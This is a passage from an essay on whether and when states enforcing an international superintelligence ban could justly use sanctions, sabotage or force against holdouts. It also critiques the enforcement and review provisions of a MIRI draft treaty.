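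A high estimate of the risk would not by itself justify force. On the earlier expected-deaths arithmetic, a government that thought superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone might favour bombing a closed building even if there was only a 1 in 400 chance that someone was making it there. By that standard, almost any secretive state could become a target. Refusing to admit inspectors is some evidence of a secret project, but it is not proof, as Iraq showed in 2003. Members would need positive evidence, such as testimony from the project's staff or records of its training runs.

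**A state that openly exceeds the limits because it thinks the risk is small** is an honest holdout, but it may also endanger others. On Christiano's account its refusal may be reasonable, because AI researchers are far from the consensus he would need to dismiss it. An appeal to fair play would add little, since the state does not want the good on these terms. An appeal to mutual gain would not help either, because the state believes it would lose a valuable technology.

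The argument from danger still applies, but it depends on the particular model. If the state planned to train a translation system with twice the permitted computing power, members could publish their objections, ban the product from their markets, and refuse to sell the state more chips. They would struggle to justify much more while their own older models, trained with far more computing power, remained in use. They should offer the state access to those models, since access might be all it wanted.

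The case for sanctions would be stronger if the state was building a system that could conduct AI research by itself. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system could quickly improve its successors and make the limits on chips useless. Members could reasonably freeze the project's assets if independent scientists who examined it agreed that its safeguards were inadequate. If the state's own scientists put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, members would have a strong case for sanctions without first settling the wider debate. They would possibly also have one for sabotaging the training run if milder measures had failed and the state was about to finish.

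Yudkowsky and Soares hope that force would not be needed. They think any government that understood the danger from AI would want a ban, and that even leaders who disagreed would not risk defying a coalition of world powers. That is a reasonable prediction about what a threat could achieve, but it does not show that the threat would be fair, because they assume the dissenting government is wrong. If the coalition overestimated the danger, it would deprive the holdout's people of medicines or wealth they could have had, and a successful ban would prevent anyone from discovering the mistake.

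**A great power racing ahead** could be the most dangerous holdout. If it sought a decisive military lead, it would be endangering other countries for its own advantage and would have little claim to be left alone. But members would also run the greatest risk by using force against it.

Suppose that a strike on a holdout's data centres had a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. That is 200 million expected deaths. A strike that was certain to stop the holdout's AI project would prevent more expected deaths than it caused only if the project had more than a 2.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. If the strike had a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

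The expert estimates quoted earlier fall on both sides of these figures. If they applied to this one project, a strike that was sure to work would be worthwhile at the median AI expert's 3 per cent, but one that might fail would not. Neither would be worthwhile at the median superforecaster's estimate, and both would be at Bengio's. The disagreement among experts therefore decides the result here, whereas it hardly mattered for smaller states because almost every published estimate exceeded the break-even risk. The estimates are also for AI in general, and the danger from a single project could be far smaller, which is a further reason not to base an attack on them.

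Denying equipment would be much safer. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make essential machines, chips and memory, could slow even the United States or China by cutting off supplies. But they would face heavy retaliation, and Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons while China claims its territory. The country cut off would also keep the chips it already had, which might last long enough to finish the project.

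Members could threaten to resume their own development, but carrying out the threat could endanger the bystanders the regime was meant to protect. MIRI expects that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not sure they could stop a rival. That would be understandable, but a state that joined a dangerous race would still have to justify its own decision to everyone else.

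Covert sabotage might delay a training run without killing anybody. Members of the regime could defend it if they had specific evidence of a grave danger, had offered to stop their own projects under mutual inspection, and were about to lose their last good chance to act. A great power might still treat the sabotage as an act of war. A state that only wanted to stay ahead could not use this defence, because a rival's safe project would threaten its lead as much as a dangerous one.

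### Founders who judge themselves

The four cases assumed a fair regime. The MIRI draft includes some of the safeguards that could partly replace a holdout's consent, but its Council has too much control over the other safeguards.

The draft does best at applying the rules to the founders. The United States and China would have to stop training larger models. Inspectors from each country could block training runs in the other, and both governments would still use their own intelligence services to watch for violations, so neither would have to trust an agency that its rival might control. However, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either founder could veto an inspection of itself. Both could also keep using the models they had trained before the limits took effect.

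A holdout would have much less protection than a member. If one member suspects another of breaking the rules, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A non-member has no right to such a hearing before members act against it. The draft also doesn't provide for compensation to people harmed by a mistaken strike. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it leaves, members may act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

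The most serious weakness is in the rules for who may start an attack and who reviews it. Article XII lets any single member take Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval, so the most alarmed government could act for everyone. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but its positive decisions require consensus. If that rule covers its reviews, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. If the two had planned the attack together, no independent party would review it.

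Scher and colleagues defend the Council by arguing that the distribution of power makes any agreement unworkable without both countries, and that a small Council can respond quickly as the technology changes. They expect negotiations to decide which other states might join it. Their arguments explain why both countries need a large say over the limits, but not why they alone should judge attacks on third countries. A separate panel could review those attacks without delaying any change to the limits.

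They also argue that states will act against threats to their security regardless of any treaty. Other arms-control agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. They hope that describing it openly will deter holdouts more effectively and prevent members from abusing it. They have a point, since a government is easier to hold to account once it has published its targets and its conditions for stopping. But Article XII forbids members to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets its requirements. If the founders can protect themselves from an adverse finding, this ban may remove one of the few deterrents to careless action on their part.

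Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that the agreement could encourage authoritarian government by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong reason to prefer some regime to none, but a weaker defence of this particular Council, because members could limit the same companies while giving other states more control over enforcement.

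Scher and colleagues offer their text as an example for governments to negotiate over, so it could change without losing its main limits. Members could require prior approval for force except in an emergency, give non-members a hearing, and set aside money to compensate victims of a mistaken attack. They could also let neutral reviewers suspend sanctions. Some of the countries that endorsed the September call might supply the reviewers, since most of them have no leading AI developer. The United States and China would have to accept that these reviewers could rule against them, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.
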